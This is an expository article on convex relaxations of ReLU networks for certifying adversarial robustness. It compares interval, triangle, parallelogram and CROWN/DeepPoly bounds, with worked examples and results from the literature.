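# Convex relaxations of ReLU for certifying neural network robustness, and how tight they are

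## What certification asks, and why a relaxation gives only a lower bound on the robust radius

Certifying a neural network's robustness means proving that no small change to a given input alters the network's decision. Researchers took up the problem after the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ very little from an ordinary image or measurement but that the network misclassifies. An attack, meaning a search for such an input, can show that a network is fragile, but a failed attack does not show that the network is safe, because the search may have missed an adversarial example. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that defences that looked successful at publication have often been defeated by attacks invented later.

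A verifier is a program that produces such proofs. Many verifiers use convex relaxation, which replaces the exact set of values a network can produce with a larger set of simpler shape. They then compute the worst case over the larger set. As a result, they fail to prove some true claims, and how many depends on how closely the larger set fits the exact one. A yearly competition now compares verifiers of all kinds on equal-cost hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part in the latest round, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

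### The certification problem

Each layer of a feedforward network takes the vector x from the previous layer and computes Wx + b, using a weight matrix W and a bias vector b learned in training. Every layer except the last then applies an activation function to each entry of the result. In a ReLU network, this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The last layer outputs one score per class, and the network's decision is the class with the highest score.

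A ReLU is "on" when its input is positive and "off" otherwise. If we fix which ReLUs are on, everything else is linear, so all the difficulty below comes from ReLUs switching between on and off.

The perturbation ball around an input is the set of inputs within distance epsilon of it. Unless stated otherwise, distance is measured in the l-infinity norm, so each coordinate (each pixel, for an image) may change independently by up to epsilon. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. The decision is correct if the margin against every rival is positive, so certification means minimizing the margin over the ball for each rival and checking that the minimum is positive. The robust radius is the largest epsilon for which no input in the ball changes the decision.

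Bounding the margin between two class scores directly can give a tighter bound than bounding each score separately and subtracting, because the worst input for one score is seldom the worst for the other. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, improve their bound this way. They replace the last layer's weights with the difference of the two classes' rows, so that the network outputs the margin.

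### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take two inputs x1 and x2, both 0 at the point of interest, so that the ball of radius e is the square in which each lies between -e and e. Three ReLUs follow, and then the margin m against a single rival:

- r1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- r2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
- r3 = ReLU(x1)
- m = 1 + r3/2 - r1 - r2

At the centre, m = 1 and the decision is correct. We can find the exact worst case by cutting the square along its diagonals into four triangles. Within each triangle, r1 and r2 do not change state, and r3 can switch only where x1 changes sign.

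| Part of the square | r1 | r2 | r3 | Margin | Smallest margin there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right triangle | x1 + x2 | x1 - x2 | x1 | 1 - 1.5 x1 | 1 - 1.5e, all along the edge x1 = e |
| Left triangle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper triangle, x1 ≥ 0 | x1 + x2 | 0 | x1 | 1 - x1/2 - x2 | 1 - 1.5e, at the corner (e, e) |
| Upper triangle, x1 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 0 | 0 | 1 - x1 - x2 | 1 - e, at (0, e) |

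The lower triangle mirrors the upper one, with r1 and r2 exchanged. So m is never below 1 - 1.5e, and it equals that value when x1 = e, for any x2 in the square. This minimum is positive when e is below 2/3, so the decision holds throughout the square. At e = 2/3 the minimum is zero and the two classes tie. For larger e the rival class wins somewhere in the square, so the robust radius is 2/3.

The reachable set of the hidden layer consists of all triples (r1, r2, r3) that some input in the square produces. The right triangle of inputs maps onto a flat triangle with corners (0, 0, 0), (2e, 0, e) and (0, 2e, e). The upper triangle maps onto a flat triangle in the plane r2 = 0, with corners (0, 0, 0), (e, 0, 0) and (2e, 0, e), and the lower triangle maps onto the corresponding triangle in the plane r1 = 0. The left triangle maps to the origin. Together, these pieces look like a sheet of paper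 with its two sides folded down. A convex set contains the straight segment between any two of its points, so this set is not convex. The points (e, 0, 0) and (0, e, 0) are both reachable, but their midpoint (e/2, e/2, 0) is not, because r3 must equal half the sum of r1 and r2 whenever both are positive.

### Why nobody simply computes the exact minimum

Three ReLUs have eight on/off combinations, six of which occur in the example. With n ReLUs there can be 2^n, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. This growth was the main obstacle for the verifier that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented in *Reluplex*. They also claimed to prove that the underlying problem is NP-complete, which would rule out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. The problem is NP-complete, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural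 Networks*, found that the proof was flawed because a component meant to force each input to be nearly 0 or nearly 1 also allowed every value in between. They repaired the proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with just one layer and one output.

The problem is hard because the on/off state of each ReLU is unknown. Once those states are fixed, it becomes a linear program (minimizing a linear function under linear constraints), which can be solved in polynomial time. Certification is therefore tractable for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, however many inputs they have. Approximating the radius can also be hard. For the l1 norm, which adds up the changes to all coordinates, Weng and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons. For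 10,000 neurons that factor is roughly 9. Every polynomial-time certificate for l1 perturbations is therefore badly loose on some network, though the theorem concerns only the worst case and does not cover the l-infinity norm.

Exact solvers take exponential time in the worst case but are designed to avoid it in practice. Some use mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Given proven bounds l < 0 < u on the input z of a ReLU, Tjeng and colleagues encode its output y with a switch a that is either 0 or 1 and the four constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua and y ≤ z - l(1 - a). Setting a = 1 forces y = z, setting a = 0 forces y = 0, and the solver searches over the switches. Others use SMT (satisfiability modulo theories), which combines logical case analysis with arithmetic and treats each ReLU as an either-or statement. Splitting every ReLU into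 its two cases produces up to 2^n linear problems for n ReLUs. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes how Reluplex postpones these splits by first trying to solve the linear part without the ReLU constraints. Reluplex verified properties of the networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which have 300 ReLUs each, although a single query could take hours. The mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, largely because most of those ReLUs provably stay on or stay off throughout the ball and so need no case split.

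A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it decides every case given enough time. Exact solvers are both, while relaxations are sound but incomplete, so they may fail to certify a true claim. Under a time limit, a complete verifier can also leave cases undecided. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran the mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit on networks for MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. For an ordinarily trained network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and epsilon = 0.05, the solver showed that at least 53% of the test images were misclassified or vulnerable and that 6% were neither, leaving 41% undecided. For a network of the same size trained to suit relaxed bounds, at epsilon = 0.1, it decided every image.

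### The lower-bound argument

A run of the network can be recorded as a vector containing the input and every intermediate value the network computes from it. S is the set of these vectors for all inputs in the ball. The margin is a linear function of the vector, and certification means finding its minimum over S. S is hard to minimize over because each ReLU's input and output must lie on a bent line. A convex relaxation replaces each bent line with a convex region that contains it (the next section compares these regions), which enlarges S to a convex set C. If the regions have straight edges and the ball is an l-infinity ball, minimizing the margin over C is a linear program.

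The argument for soundness takes three steps.

1. Every record in S also lies in C, including the one with the smallest margin. The minimum over C is therefore no larger than the minimum over S.
2. If the minimum over C is positive, the minimum over S is positive too. Every input in the ball then has a positive margin, and the network is robust on the ball.
3. If the minimum over C is zero or negative, nothing follows. The true minimum may be negative as well, or the relaxed minimum may sit at a point of C that no input produces.

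Step 1 uses only the fact that C contains S, so the verifier does not need to solve the relaxed problem exactly. Any provable lower bound on the minimum over C is enough, and the fastest methods stop once they have one.

The example network illustrates step 3. A very crude relaxation keeps only the range of each ReLU output, without the dependencies between them. It lets r1 and r2 take any values between 0 and 2e, and r3 any value between 0 and e. This box is convex and contains the reachable set. The smallest margin over it is 1 - 4e, at r1 = r2 = 2e and r3 = 0. No input gives those values, since r1 = 2e needs x2 = e while r2 = 2e needs x2 = -e, and either output value makes r3 equal to e. At e = 0.3, the smallest margin over the box is -0.2, while the true smallest margin is 0.55. The box can certify only radii below 1/4, while the robust radius is 2/3.

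Convexity alone does not cause this loss. Since m is linear in (r1, r2, r3), its minimum over the convex hull of the reachable set (the smallest convex set that contains it) is 1 - 1.5e, the same as over the reachable set itself. But describing the hull for a whole network is as hard as the original problem, so practical methods use a larger set. The relaxation that Salman and colleagues call optimal takes the convex hull of one nonlinear step at a time, and for networks with two or more hidden layers, the result is strictly larger than the hull of all the steps taken together.

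### Bracketing the truth from both sides

The certified radius is the largest epsilon at which a given verifier proved robustness. By step 2 it never exceeds the robust radius. Attacks work from the other side. The usual one, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at some point of the ball, computes in which direction the margin falls, takes a step that way, moves the point back into the ball if it has left it, and repeats. When PGD finds a misclassified input at distance d, the robust radius cannot be larger than d. Hence

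certified radius ≤ robust radius ≤ radius of the smallest successful attack.

Tang (2022) notes in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* that a failed attack adds nothing to this chain. In the example with e = 1, the worst margin is -0.5, but PGD started at (-0.5, 0) stays at a margin of 1 because all three ReLUs are off there and the gradient is zero. The same happens from anywhere inside the left triangle, which is a quarter of the square. PGD does better when started elsewhere. The input (0.7, 0) has margin -0.05, so the robust radius is at most 0.7, and the box certificate shows that it is at least 1/4.

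A gap between the certified radius and the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation an attack finds does not show which of them is far from the true robust radius. For very small networks, we can compute the true radius and compare. Weng and colleagues computed all three values for MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, averaging over 100 images.

| Network | Best certified radius (linear program) | Exact radius (Reluplex) | Attack |
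|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 3 layers of 20 | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |

With two layers, the attack overshoots the exact radius by about 4% and the certificate falls short of it by nearly 60%. With three layers both errors grow, but the certificate's error still accounts for most of the gap between the two radii. The table has no exact radius for networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, because Reluplex could not handle them. For these networks, the attack radius was about four times the certified one with two layers, six times with three and sixteen times with four, though the four-layer certified radius comes from a faster, somewhat looser bound than the linear program. Judging by the small networks, the relaxation may well account for nearly all of that gap, but its share is uncertain because the attack's own error had already grown from 4% to 19% with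 one extra layer of 20 neurons.

### Searching for the certified radius

A verifier gives a yes-or-no result at a single epsilon, and a radius is found by bisection. The search keeps a lower value at which the certificate succeeded and an upper value at which it failed, then tests the midpoint. The midpoint replaces the lower value if the certificate succeeds there and the upper value if it fails. Ten trials shrink the interval about a thousandfold. With the exact minimum of the example network and a starting interval from 0 to 1, the trials are 0.5 (success), 0.75 (failure), 0.625 (success) and 0.6875 (failure), and they converge on 2/3. The lower value should be reported as the radius because it is the one that has been proved. PGD radii come from the same kind of search, with the attack in place of the verifier.

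Each trial requires a full run of the verifier, so people stop the search early when the method is slow, which affects published comparisons. Salman and colleagues searched to a tolerance of 0.00001 with their fastest bound, but for the slower linear programs they used a tolerance of 5% of the fast bound's radius. For several networks in their results, the linear programs' radius is exactly 5% above the fast bound's (0.16083 against 0.15317, for instance). A difference of that size is one step of the search, so it is a poor measure of how much tighter the linear programs' bound is.

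Bisection also assumes that if a certificate fails at one radius, it fails at every larger one. This holds for the true minimum, because a larger ball contains the smaller one, but it may not hold for a relaxed bound. CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used verifiers that compute the same bound, bound an undecided ReLU from below with a straight line. If the ReLU's input z lies in the interval [l, u], they use the line z when u is larger than the absolute value of l, and the line 0 otherwise. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) states that with this rule a small change in the interval can change the final bound a lot. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) shows such a jump as one of the network's weights varies. The bound is 1 when the weight is zero or negative, and drops almost to 0 as soon as the weight becomes positive.

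Changing the radius can trigger the same switch. Let a network have one input x between -e and e, an inner value p = 0.1 + x - 2 ReLU(-x - 0.5), and margin 0.5 + ReLU(p). The margin is never below 0.5, so the decision is safe at every radius. For e between 0.5 and 0.6, the proven interval for p runs from 1.1 - 3e to 0.1 + e, the rule selects the line p, and the bound on the margin is 1.6 - 3e, which turns negative at about 0.533. At e = 0.6 the two ends of the interval are equally far from zero, the rule switches to the line 0, and the bound rises to 0.5. A bisection that first tries 0.55 will settle near 0.533 and miss every larger radius that the same verifier could have certified. The radius it returns is sound but smaller than necessary. A success at 0.6 also certifies 0.55, even though the bound computed at 0.55 is negative, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one.

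## Bounding each ReLU's input and choosing a shape to replace it

Before a verifier can replace a ReLU with a convex shape, it needs limits on the ReLU's input z. If z could be anything, the smallest convex region containing the graph of y = max(0, z) would be everything on or above the graph, because segments joining far-apart points of the graph pass arbitrarily high above z = 0. That region puts no upper limit on y, so in the example network, where r1 and r2 reduce the margin, the margin would have no lower limit. The verifier therefore proves a lower bound l and an upper bound u on z that hold for every input in the ball. The range [l, u] is called the ReLU's pre-activation interval.

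### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest way to get these intervals is interval arithmetic, usually under the name interval bound propagation (IBP). It carries a range for every neuron through the network, one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store each range as a centre and a radius. For a layer that computes Wx + b, the update is

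- new centre = W × (old centre) + b
- new radius = |W| × (old radius)

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The pre-activation interval runs from the centre minus the radius to the centre plus the radius. ReLU never decreases, so its output lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u), and this range goes into the next layer. Bounding the whole network costs about as much as running it twice.

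In the example network, both inputs have centre 0 and radius e. The ReLU r1 receives x1 + x2, which has radius e + e = 2e. The input to r2, x1 - x2, also has radius 2e, because the radius depends only on the absolute values of the weights. The input to r3 has radius e. The pre-activation intervals are [-2e, 2e] for r1 and r2 and [-e, e] for r3. These intervals are exact because the coordinates of an l-infinity ball vary independently, so some corner of the square attains each extreme.

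Applying the ReLUs to these intervals gives the crude box from the previous section, so IBP's bound on the margin is 1 - 4e and its certified radius is 1/4.

Bounding each class score separately, instead of the margin, can loosen the bound further. Suppose the correct class has the score 1 + r3 and the rival has r1 + r2 + r3/2, so that their difference is still m. The correct class's score is at least 1 and the rival's is at most 4.5e, so the lower bound on m falls to 1 - 4.5e. This bound is looser because it takes r3 to be 0 in one score and e in the other.

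### Stable and unstable neurons

The ReLU is always on when l ≥ 0, so y = z, and always off when u ≤ 0, so y = 0. Both functions are linear, so a verifier can represent these stable neurons exactly. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs a relaxation.

If a neuron in the first hidden layer receives the value c at the original input, and the absolute values of its weights add up to s, its interval is [c - es, c + es]. The neuron is unstable once e exceeds |c|/s. A larger ball therefore makes more neurons unstable and widens the intervals of those that already were. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues found that the running time of their verifier DeepZ rises with e, because every unstable neuron adds a term to the calculation. In the example network, c is 0 for all three ReLUs, so they are unstable at every radius.

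### How a loose interval harms the layers after it

IBP's intervals are usually too wide from the second hidden layer on, because interval arithmetic adds up the extremes of the previous layer's outputs. Those outputs all depend on the same inputs and often cannot reach their extremes together.

Suppose e = 0.3 and the example network has one more neuron, in a second layer, that receives z = r1 + r2 - 0.6. IBP lets r1 and r2 each range from 0 to 0.6, so its interval for z is [-0.6, 0.6]. But r1 + r2 never exceeds 0.6, because the sum equals 2 x1 when both are on, so the new neuron is always off and outputs 0. IBP's interval still makes it count as unstable, and even the tightest convex shape for that interval allows an output of 0.3 at z = 0.

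Loose bounds also enlarge the shapes of neurons that really are unstable. The tightest convex shape over [l, u] rises above the ReLU by at most u|l|/(u + |l|), at z = 0. Doubling both l and u doubles this gap. The next layer multiplies the gap by its weights and adds it to the gaps from other neurons.

IBP's intervals can widen quickly from layer to layer. Suppose every neuron in a hypothetical layer has 100 incoming weights, half of them 0.1 and half -0.1, and no bias. If each input to the layer lies in [0, r], IBP bounds every pre-activation by [-5r, 5r] and every ReLU output by [0, 5r]. Four such layers in sequence widen the range by a factor of 625.

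Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that IBP is often loose on arbitrary networks, but they found that training can adapt a network to make the bound tight. Their training loss includes the worst case that IBP allows, and they raise epsilon slowly from zero. On MNIST at epsilon = 0.3, the verified error (the share of test images not proven to be classified both correctly and robustly) fell from an earlier best of 19.32% to 8.05%. They computed the 8.05% with a mixed-integer solver, using a linear program as a fallback, so it measures how verifiable the networks became, not how many images IBP alone could certify.

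If a network was not trained this way, a verifier can compute tighter intervals instead. It can bound any neuron's input as it bounds the margin, using a relaxation of all the earlier layers. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), which introduced DeepPoly, works through a network whose first two ReLUs are our r1 and r2 with e = 1. DeepPoly's linear bounds, which the next section explains, give an upper bound of 3 on r1 + r2. IBP gives 4, and the true maximum is 2. For the extra neuron above, an equally tight bound shrinks the interval from [-0.6, 0.6] to [-0.6, 0.3]. The neuron is still unstable, but the false output at z = 0 drops from 0.3 to 0.2.

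Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, starts from interval arithmetic, builds a linear program from the relaxed ReLUs, and minimizes and maximizes every neuron's value in it. The new intervals give smaller shapes and therefore a tighter linear program, so he can repeat the procedure. He also adds the condition that a counterexample would have to meet, which in our setting is a margin of zero or less. The intervals then need to hold only for inputs that might break the claim. Each round requires solving two linear programs per neuron, and Salman and colleagues note that practical networks can have millions of neurons.

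### The triangle

Ehlers also supplied the tightest shape for a single unstable ReLU. It consists of all points (z, y) that satisfy

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l)

The last line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The three boundary lines meet in pairs at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so the region is the triangle with these corners.

This triangle is the convex hull of the graph, the smallest convex set that contains it. The graph consists of two segments, from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (u, u). Both are sides of the triangle, so the triangle contains the graph. All three corners of the triangle lie on the graph, so any convex set that contains the graph also contains the corners, and therefore the whole triangle.

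The mixed-integer encoding in the previous section gives the same triangle if we let its switch a take any value between 0 and 1. The upper limits y ≤ ua and y ≤ z - l(1 - a) then allow the largest y when they are equal, at a = (z - l)/(u - l). Substituting this value gives y ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l), which is Ehlers's upper line.

The triangle requires y to be at least 0 and at least z. A linear program can use both constraints, but fast verifiers carry only one linear expression per bound from layer to layer. Singh and colleagues use only one lower line in DeepPoly because, with two, the number of constraints could grow too large as the analysis moves through the network. Fast methods therefore lose part of the triangle's accuracy, and which part depends on the method.

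### The parallelogram

Fast-Lin, the verifier of Weng and colleagues, keeps the triangle's upper line and adds a parallel lower line through the origin. With the slope λ = u/(u - l), the shape is

λz ≤ y ≤ λ(z - l).

It is a parallelogram with vertical sides at z = l and z = u. DeepZ arrives at the same shape from zonotopes. A zonotope is a set in which each value equals a centre plus a weighted sum of terms that range over [-1, 1], and different values may share terms. This sharing records how neurons move together, which IBP loses. For an unstable ReLU, DeepZ writes the output as

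y = λz + μ + μt, with μ = u|l|/(2(u + |l|)),

where t is a new term between -1 and 1. Because t varies independently of z, the shape must have the same height at every z, and a triangle is impossible.

Other slopes between 0 and 1 also give valid parallelograms. If the slope is below λ, the height must be (1 - slope) × u for the top edge to reach the corner (u, u). If the slope is above λ, the height must be slope × |l| for the top edge to reach (l, 0). The height falls as the slope increases to λ and rises after that, so λ gives the smallest area. At slope 0 the parallelogram is the box 0 ≤ y ≤ u, which is why Tang treats IBP as a parallelogram method too.

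Since Fast-Lin and DeepZ use the same shape, they should certify about equally well. In the DeepZ paper, Singh and colleagues found that the two had the same precision on an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, and that DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) still uses this shape, keeping stable neurons exact and adding one new term for each unstable one.

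### The adaptive two-line shape

CROWN and DeepPoly keep the upper line but don't require the lower line to be parallel to it. The lower bound becomes y ≥ αz, where any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. A slope above 1 would put the line above the ReLU for positive z, and a negative slope would do the same for negative z.

Both verifiers set α to either 0 or 1, depending on which side of zero takes up more of the interval. Setting α = 0 gives the lower bound y ≥ 0, which is exact for negative z but too low for positive z. Setting α = 1 gives y ≥ z, which is exact for positive z but allows outputs down to l for negative z, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

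*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CROWN, measured the gain from this freedom over Fast-Lin. On an MNIST network with four layers and 1,024 neurons per layer, the average certified radius rose 21%, from 0.00823 to 0.00997. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, it rose 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169. The averages are over 100 images, with one randomly chosen rival class per image. CROWN took roughly twice as long to compute. The two methods use the same upper line, so the gain comes from the lower slopes, including their effect on the intervals of later layers.

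The looser shapes are still used because they are faster. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test with 750,000 verification queries in which DeepPoly took 8.08 times as long as DeepZ and 9.54 times as long as the box, so the researchers left DeepPoly out of their main comparison. By the same figures, DeepZ, which uses the parallelogram, took only about 18% longer than the box.

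### Comparing the shapes by area

The table lists the shapes in order of area on [-1, 3], with λ = u/(u - l) as before. Because l is negative, -l equals |l|.

| Shape | Lower limit on y | Upper limit on y | Corners | Area | Area on [-1, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0 and z | λ(z - l) | (l, 0), (0, 0), (u, u) | -ul/2 | 1.5 |
| Two lines, α = 1 | z | λ(z - l) | (l, l), (l, 0), (u, u) | -l(u - l)/2 | 2 |
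| Parallelogram, α = λ | λz | λ(z - l) | (l, λl), (l, 0), (u, λu), (u, u) | -ul | 3 |
| Two lines, α = 0 | 0 | λ(z - l) | (l, 0), (u, 0), (u, u) | u(u - l)/2 | 6 |
| Box | 0 | u | (l, 0), (l, u), (u, 0), (u, u) | u(u - l) | 12 |

Each shape's area follows from its corners. The triangle has a base of length |l| along the z-axis and height u, so its area is u|l|/2. The parallelogram has vertical height λ|l| and width u + |l|, so its area is u|l|, twice the triangle's. The shape with α = 0 is a right triangle with base u + |l| and height u, so its area is u(u + |l|)/2. The shape with α = 1 is a triangle with a vertical side of length |l| at z = l and the opposite corner u + |l| away, so its area is |l|(u + |l|)/2.

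For a general slope α, start from the triangle's area and add what the lower line lets in beneath the graph. To the left of zero this is a sliver of area αl²/2, and to the right one of area (1 - α)u²/2. The total is

A(α) = u|l|/2 + αl²/2 + (1 - α)u²/2.

This is linear in α with slope (l² - u²)/2, so it is smallest at α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and at α = 0 if u is smaller. CROWN and DeepPoly follow this rule. The parallelogram's slope lies strictly between 0 and 1, so its area can never be smaller than that of the shape the rule selects.

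When u = |l|, the area is the same for every α, and CROWN takes slope 1 while DeepPoly takes slope 0. In the one-input network at the end of the previous section, the bound therefore recovers exactly at e = 0.6 with DeepPoly's rule and just above 0.6 with CROWN's.

### Which shape lies inside which

If two relaxations use the same intervals and one's shape lies inside the other's for every neuron, minimizing the margin over the smaller shapes never gives a worse bound. The triangle lies inside every other shape in the table. The shape with α = 0 lies inside the box and has exactly half its area.

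In every other pair in the table, each shape contains points that the other excludes. This is true of the shapes with α = 0 and α = 1 and the parallelogram because their lower lines have different slopes and cross at the origin, so in any pair each line is the tighter bound on one side of zero. The triangle is the overlap of the shapes with α = 0 and α = 1, so a method that could keep both lower lines would be as tight as the triangle.

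The parallelogram has a smaller area than the box, but the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls the two incomparable because the parallelogram allows negative outputs. In the example network, the parallelogram allows r1 to fall to -e, while the box keeps r1 at 0 or above. The shape with α = 1 is incomparable with the box for the same reason.

When neither of two bounding methods is always tighter, a verifier can combine them. If it has proved two intervals for the same neuron, the true value lies in both, so it also lies in their overlap. Tang's general algorithm computes one interval by IBP and another from linear bounds, then keeps the larger lower end and the smaller upper end. The resulting interval is never looser than IBP's.

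### Equal areas in the example network

Every pre-activation interval in the example network is symmetric about zero, so the two-line shape has the same area whatever its lower slope, and the area rule doesn't determine which slope to use. For r1 and r2, on [-2e, 2e], the triangle has area 2e², the two-line shape 4e², and the box 8e². For r3, on [-e, e], the areas are e²/2, e² and 2e².

The bounds on the margin still depend on the slope. Bounding m = 1 + r3/2 - r1 - r2 from below requires upper limits on r1 and r2, which enter with a minus sign, and a lower limit on r3. Only the lower slope of r3 therefore affects the result. The true smallest margin occurs at x1 = e, where r3 equals e. The lower line αx1 gives 0 there for α = 0, e/2 for α = 1/2 and the exact value e for α = 1. At x1 = -e, α = 0 is the most accurate and α = 1 the least, but accuracy matters little there because the margin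 is far from its minimum.

A shape's area counts all values of z equally and does not depend on the sign of a neuron's coefficient in the margin. CROWN's tie rule happens to select the useful slope for r3, while DeepPoly's selects the other extreme, so the two verifiers certify different radii for this network even though their shapes have equal areas.

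## Passing linear bounds back to the input and tuning their slopes

Once every unstable ReLU has a line above it and a line below it, a verifier can bound the margin without a linear-programming solver. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, then replaces each output with one of its two lines, leaving a linear expression in the previous layer's values. Repeating this back to the input gives a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. A short formula gives this function's minimum over the ball. The procedure is called backward bound propagation because, like backpropagation, it runs from the output to the input.

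### The backward pass

In a network with K hidden layers, layer k computes z = W_k y + b_k and outputs ReLU(z), where y is the output of the previous layer (or the input x, for the first layer). We assume the verifier already has a pre-activation interval [l, u] for every neuron. The margin between two classes is a·y + d, where y is now the output of layer K, the row vector a is the difference between the two classes' last-layer weights, and d is the difference between their biases. The verifier takes three steps for each layer, from K down to 1.

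1. It picks a line for each unstable neuron i by the sign of the coefficient a_i. If a_i is positive, a small output makes the margin small, so the lower line α_i z_i replaces the output. If a_i is negative, a large output makes the margin small, so the upper line λ_i(z_i - l_i) replaces it, with λ_i = u_i/(u_i - l_i) as before.
2. It computes the coefficients of the z_i, which are g_i = α_i a_i for positive a_i and g_i = λ_i a_i for negative a_i. Each upper line also lowers the constant d by λ_i l_i a_i, a positive number because l_i and a_i are both negative. Stable neurons need no line: g_i is a_i if the neuron is always on and 0 if it is always off.
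3. It multiplies through the weights. The new a is gW_k, and d grows by g·b_k.

No replacement raises the expression, so a·y + d remains a lower bound on the margin. After layer 1, m ≥ a·x + d for every x in the ball. Salman and colleagues call this a greedy way to solve the relaxed problem, because the verifier fixes one line per neuron at each layer and does not change it later.

What remains is to minimize a·x + d over the ball of radius ε around the original input x0. In an l-infinity ball each coordinate can move by ε against the sign of its coefficient, so the minimum is a·x0 + d minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. In an l1 ball the whole budget is best spent on the coordinate with the largest absolute coefficient, so that coefficient takes the place of the sum. The general formula is

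minimum = a·x0 + d - ε‖a‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

for an l_p ball. The l_q norm is called the dual norm of l_p. Zhang and colleagues prove the formula for every p ≥ 1, so one verifier can handle all these norms by changing the last line of its calculation and the intervals that depend on it.

### The example network worked through

In m = 1 + r3/2 - r1 - r2, the coefficients of r1 and r2 are negative, so both need their upper lines. On [-2e, 2e] the upper line is z/2 + e, which gives

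- r1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + e
- r2 ≤ (x1 - x2)/2 + e

The coefficient of r3 is positive, so r3 needs its lower line, αx1. Substituting all three gives

m ≥ 1 - 2e - (1 - α/2)x1.

The input x2 has cancelled because the backward pass keeps r1 and r2 as expressions in the same inputs, whereas IBP discards this dependence. The two upper lines add up to x1 + 2e, which is at most 3e. At e = 1, this gives DeepPoly's bound of 3 on r1 + r2 from the previous section.

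The minimum over the square is 1 - 3e + αe/2, at x1 = e. This is 1 - 3e for lower slope 0, 1 - 2.75e for the parallelogram's slope of 1/2, and 1 - 2.5e for slope 1. The corresponding certified radii are 0.333, 0.364 and 0.4, even though the three shapes have equal areas for every neuron in the network.

All three are well below the robust radius of 0.667. With slope 1, the lower line gives r3 its true value e at the worst input, so all the remaining loss comes from the upper lines, which put r1 + r2 at 3e instead of 2e for any choice of α.

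The bound's tightness also depends on the norm. In an l1 ball of radius e, x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 range only over [-e, e], and the upper line becomes z/2 + e/2. With slope 1, the same steps give 1 - e - e/2 = 1 - 1.5e. The input (e, 0) has this margin, so the bound is exact for l1 perturbations on this network.

### The cost of the intervals

The backward pass requires known intervals. In the first hidden layer, they follow directly from the weights and the dual norm. For a neuron in a later layer, the verifier treats the neuron's input as the objective and runs the same pass through the preceding layers, once for the lower end and once with all signs reversed for the upper end. The verifier has to work from the first layer to the last because each layer's lines depend on that layer's intervals.

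Computing the intervals of each layer takes most of the time. The margin against one rival class is a single row of coefficients, and passing one row back through a layer of 1,024 neurons takes about a million multiplications. Bounding a whole layer requires 1,024 rows, which takes about a billion multiplications for each earlier layer. In a network with m layers of n neurons, each of the m layers has a matrix that passes back through up to m earlier layers, and each pass takes time proportional to n³. Zhang and colleagues therefore give CROWN's total running time as on the order of m²n³.

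Passing the bounds back takes polynomial time, and almost all of the work is matrix multiplication, which computers do quickly. In tests by Weng and colleagues on an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, Fast-Lin took 0.16 seconds per image, while linear programs took 20.8 seconds and certified a radius about 10% larger. CROWN averaged 49 seconds per image on one processor core for a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 neurons.

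A verifier can also save time by using cheaper intervals. Tang describes the options as a schedule that sets how many layers back the linear bounds go for each layer:

- IBP uses no linear bounds at all.
- CROWN-IBP takes every hidden interval from interval arithmetic and runs the backward pass only for the output.
- Fast-Lin and CROWN go all the way back to the input for every layer.

CROWN-IBP loses no tightness on the example network because interval arithmetic is exact in the first hidden layer. In deeper networks, it computes its lines from IBP's wider intervals, which loosens the final bound.

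### Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and the dual network

Between 2017 and 2019 several groups arrived at forms of this calculation from different starting points.

Fast-Lin's two lines have the same slope λ, so g_i = λ_i a_i whatever the sign of a_i. The upper and lower bounds on a neuron therefore have the same coefficients and differ only in the constant, so one set of matrix products gives both. CROWN must compute separate coefficients for the two bounds, which is probably the main reason it takes roughly twice as long as Fast-Lin.

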